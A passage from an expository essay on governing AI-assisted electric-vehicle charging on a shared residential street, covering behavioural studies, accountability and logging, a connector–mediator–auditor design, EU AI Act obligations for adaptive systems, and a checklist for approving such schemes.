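Mayhorn, Jonidis and colleagues (2026), in *Microtransit Use in Rural Communities*, tested 36 messages on 74 riders of the same service. Riders said they were more likely to change their plans when a message mentioned help they had received from others, and when it named one person who would benefit instead of a group. It made no significant difference whether the message asked them to walk or to travel at another time. Riders were reporting what they intended to do, and studies with riders using the app in real time are still to come.

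People may not act on their good intentions when doing so is inconvenient. In Alberta, drivers responded to payment but not to an appeal to the common good. The riders in Wilson may be different, because their community is small and the appeals concern a particular neighbour, but only a field trial can show whether they are. The Alberta experiments and Google's rerouting of traffic measured what people actually did, but they tested payments, managed schedules and route advice. Neither they nor the *Elessar* and RAWL·E simulations tested how real people behave with agents that weigh several people's values.

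The machines can also change people's behaviour. Drivers often take turns at junctions without any rule. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado (2023) warns that driving aids might strengthen or weaken such habits. A street trial should therefore check whether neighbours still do each other favours once the chargers handle the sharing.

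### The standing to demand an explanation

Suppose the scheme passes all these tests, and car C's battery is still empty three nights in a row. Chopra and Singh define accountability as a relation in which one party has the standing to expect certain conduct from another and to call for an explanation. C's owner has that standing if the electricity company has committed to giving her one full charge in three nights.

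A log of events doesn't make one party accountable to another. Chopra and Singh give the example of a hospital that loses a patient's records to an attacker nobody can trace through any log. The patient can still hold the hospital to account. Conversely, a perfect log can point to the wrong person. If Alice gets Bob to break a rule for her, the log shows Bob's action, but Alice remains accountable for it.

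Punishment is a separate question, as it was for the nurse who gave a drug without a prescription. The company might explain that a storm had damaged the transformer, and C's owner might accept the explanation. A fixed payment for each missed charge wouldn't help her judge whether the next week would be any better.

Logs are still useful, because an explanation that nobody can check is worth little. For the street, a record made while the system runs would need to hold at least the following:

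- The rule in force that night, its version, and who adopted it.
- What the limiter knew when it decided, including each home's declared need and the transformer's capacity.
- Which norms applied, what they required, and what the software did.
- Any override, who made it and the reason they gave.
- How much electricity each home received.
- Who had promised what to whom.

The version matters because engineers can replace the rules of a running system. Without it, C's owner and the company might argue about a rule that was no longer in force that night. The amounts matter because a command in the log may not have been carried out.

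A record this detailed would also reveal when A's owner is called out at night. Each owner could see the entries about her own home and the totals for the street, and only someone who investigates complaints could see the rest.

### Connectors, mediators and an outside auditor

Boltz and colleagues propose separating these roles. Each person has a connector, a program under their sole control that holds their preferences and communicates with the system on their behalf. A mediator between the connectors and the system checks that the requirements of hard ethics, such as data protection law, are met and negotiates compromises among people's preferences within those limits. A third-party auditor takes no part in the exchanges but checks that all the elements, especially the mediator, behave as they should.

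In the hospital example, a patient could tell her connector that she is willing to let elderly patients with similar or less urgent needs go first. The mediator would check that the law allows this and compare her case with other patients' before changing the order. The system that assigns priorities would get the information it needed from the mediator and store no profile of her.

On the street, the owners' connectors would hold their travel plans, and a mediator would turn them into a schedule that stays within the 14 kW limit. This has a clear advantage over giving the company everyone's data, but it concentrates power in the mediator, which has access to all the preferences and picks the compromise. Boltz and colleagues leave open who would own and run the mediator. They also acknowledge that people might abuse the system, and they want a fallback because failed negotiations might block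 it altogether.

The auditor needs independence and access. Boltz and colleagues suggest a neutral institution, such as a body authorised by the state, and say that every element must give it a way to carry out its checks. It should look for patterns that no single complaint would reveal, such as whether the same generous patients always wait longest. But an audit doesn't replace the individual's claim. Even if it finds that the scheme works well on average, C's owner still needs an answer about her three nights.

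### Adaptive systems under the EU AI Act

Calinescu and colleagues list the EU's AI Act among the laws that apply to a care robot like theirs. The Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to risk and places most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Its definition of an AI system includes software that may show "adaptiveness after deployment". The definition is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, so a limiter that admits chargers first come, first served would probably fall outside it.

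High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they go on sale. A later change requires a new assessment if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance and the provider had not foreseen it in the first assessment. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the first assessment don't require a new one. If a charger were high-risk, its maker could document that it will learn its owner's departure times, and the charger would not need a new assessment each time it learned them.

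The high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A limiter that used AI to protect the transformer might qualify, but an ordinary home charger probably would not. Providers of high-risk systems must build in automatic logging and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must also monitor their systems after sale and, where relevant, analyse how those systems interact with other AI systems.

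None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to the *National Law Review*'s article "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery.

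### Effects that belong to no single provider

Suppose the street's four chargers come from four manufacturers and each works as documented, but together they overload the transformer. No provider has modified anything, so nothing triggers a new assessment. Two more households buying cars wouldn't trigger one either. Even if the chargers were high-risk, each provider would study its own product's interactions, using the data it had, and nobody would have the job of adding up the load.

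An AI limiter would protect the transformer but could still leave C's car uncharged every night. In safety terms, it would be working correctly. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, but the 2024 text excludes critical infrastructure from that right, so C's owner couldn't rely on it.

Other laws may cover part of this gap. Grid rules can limit the load, and competition law may apply to some pricing software. But the regulator would do better to make one party accountable for the whole street, give that party the data it needs, and require a new test when the number of chargers passes a set threshold.

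### A checklist before approval

- Ask for proof of the hard limits, and find out what the model behind the proof leaves out.
- Check whether any participant, or small group, would gain by breaking the rules.
- Read the total, the lowest share and the disparity together, with and without cheats.
- Define recovery before testing it.
- Compare simulated people with real ones in the same situation before trusting the numbers.
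- Look at who gives way most often, and whether they can afford to.
- Name the person who must explain a failure, and to whom.
- Make sure the record would let an outsider check that explanation.
- List the changes that require a new test, including growth in the number of participants.
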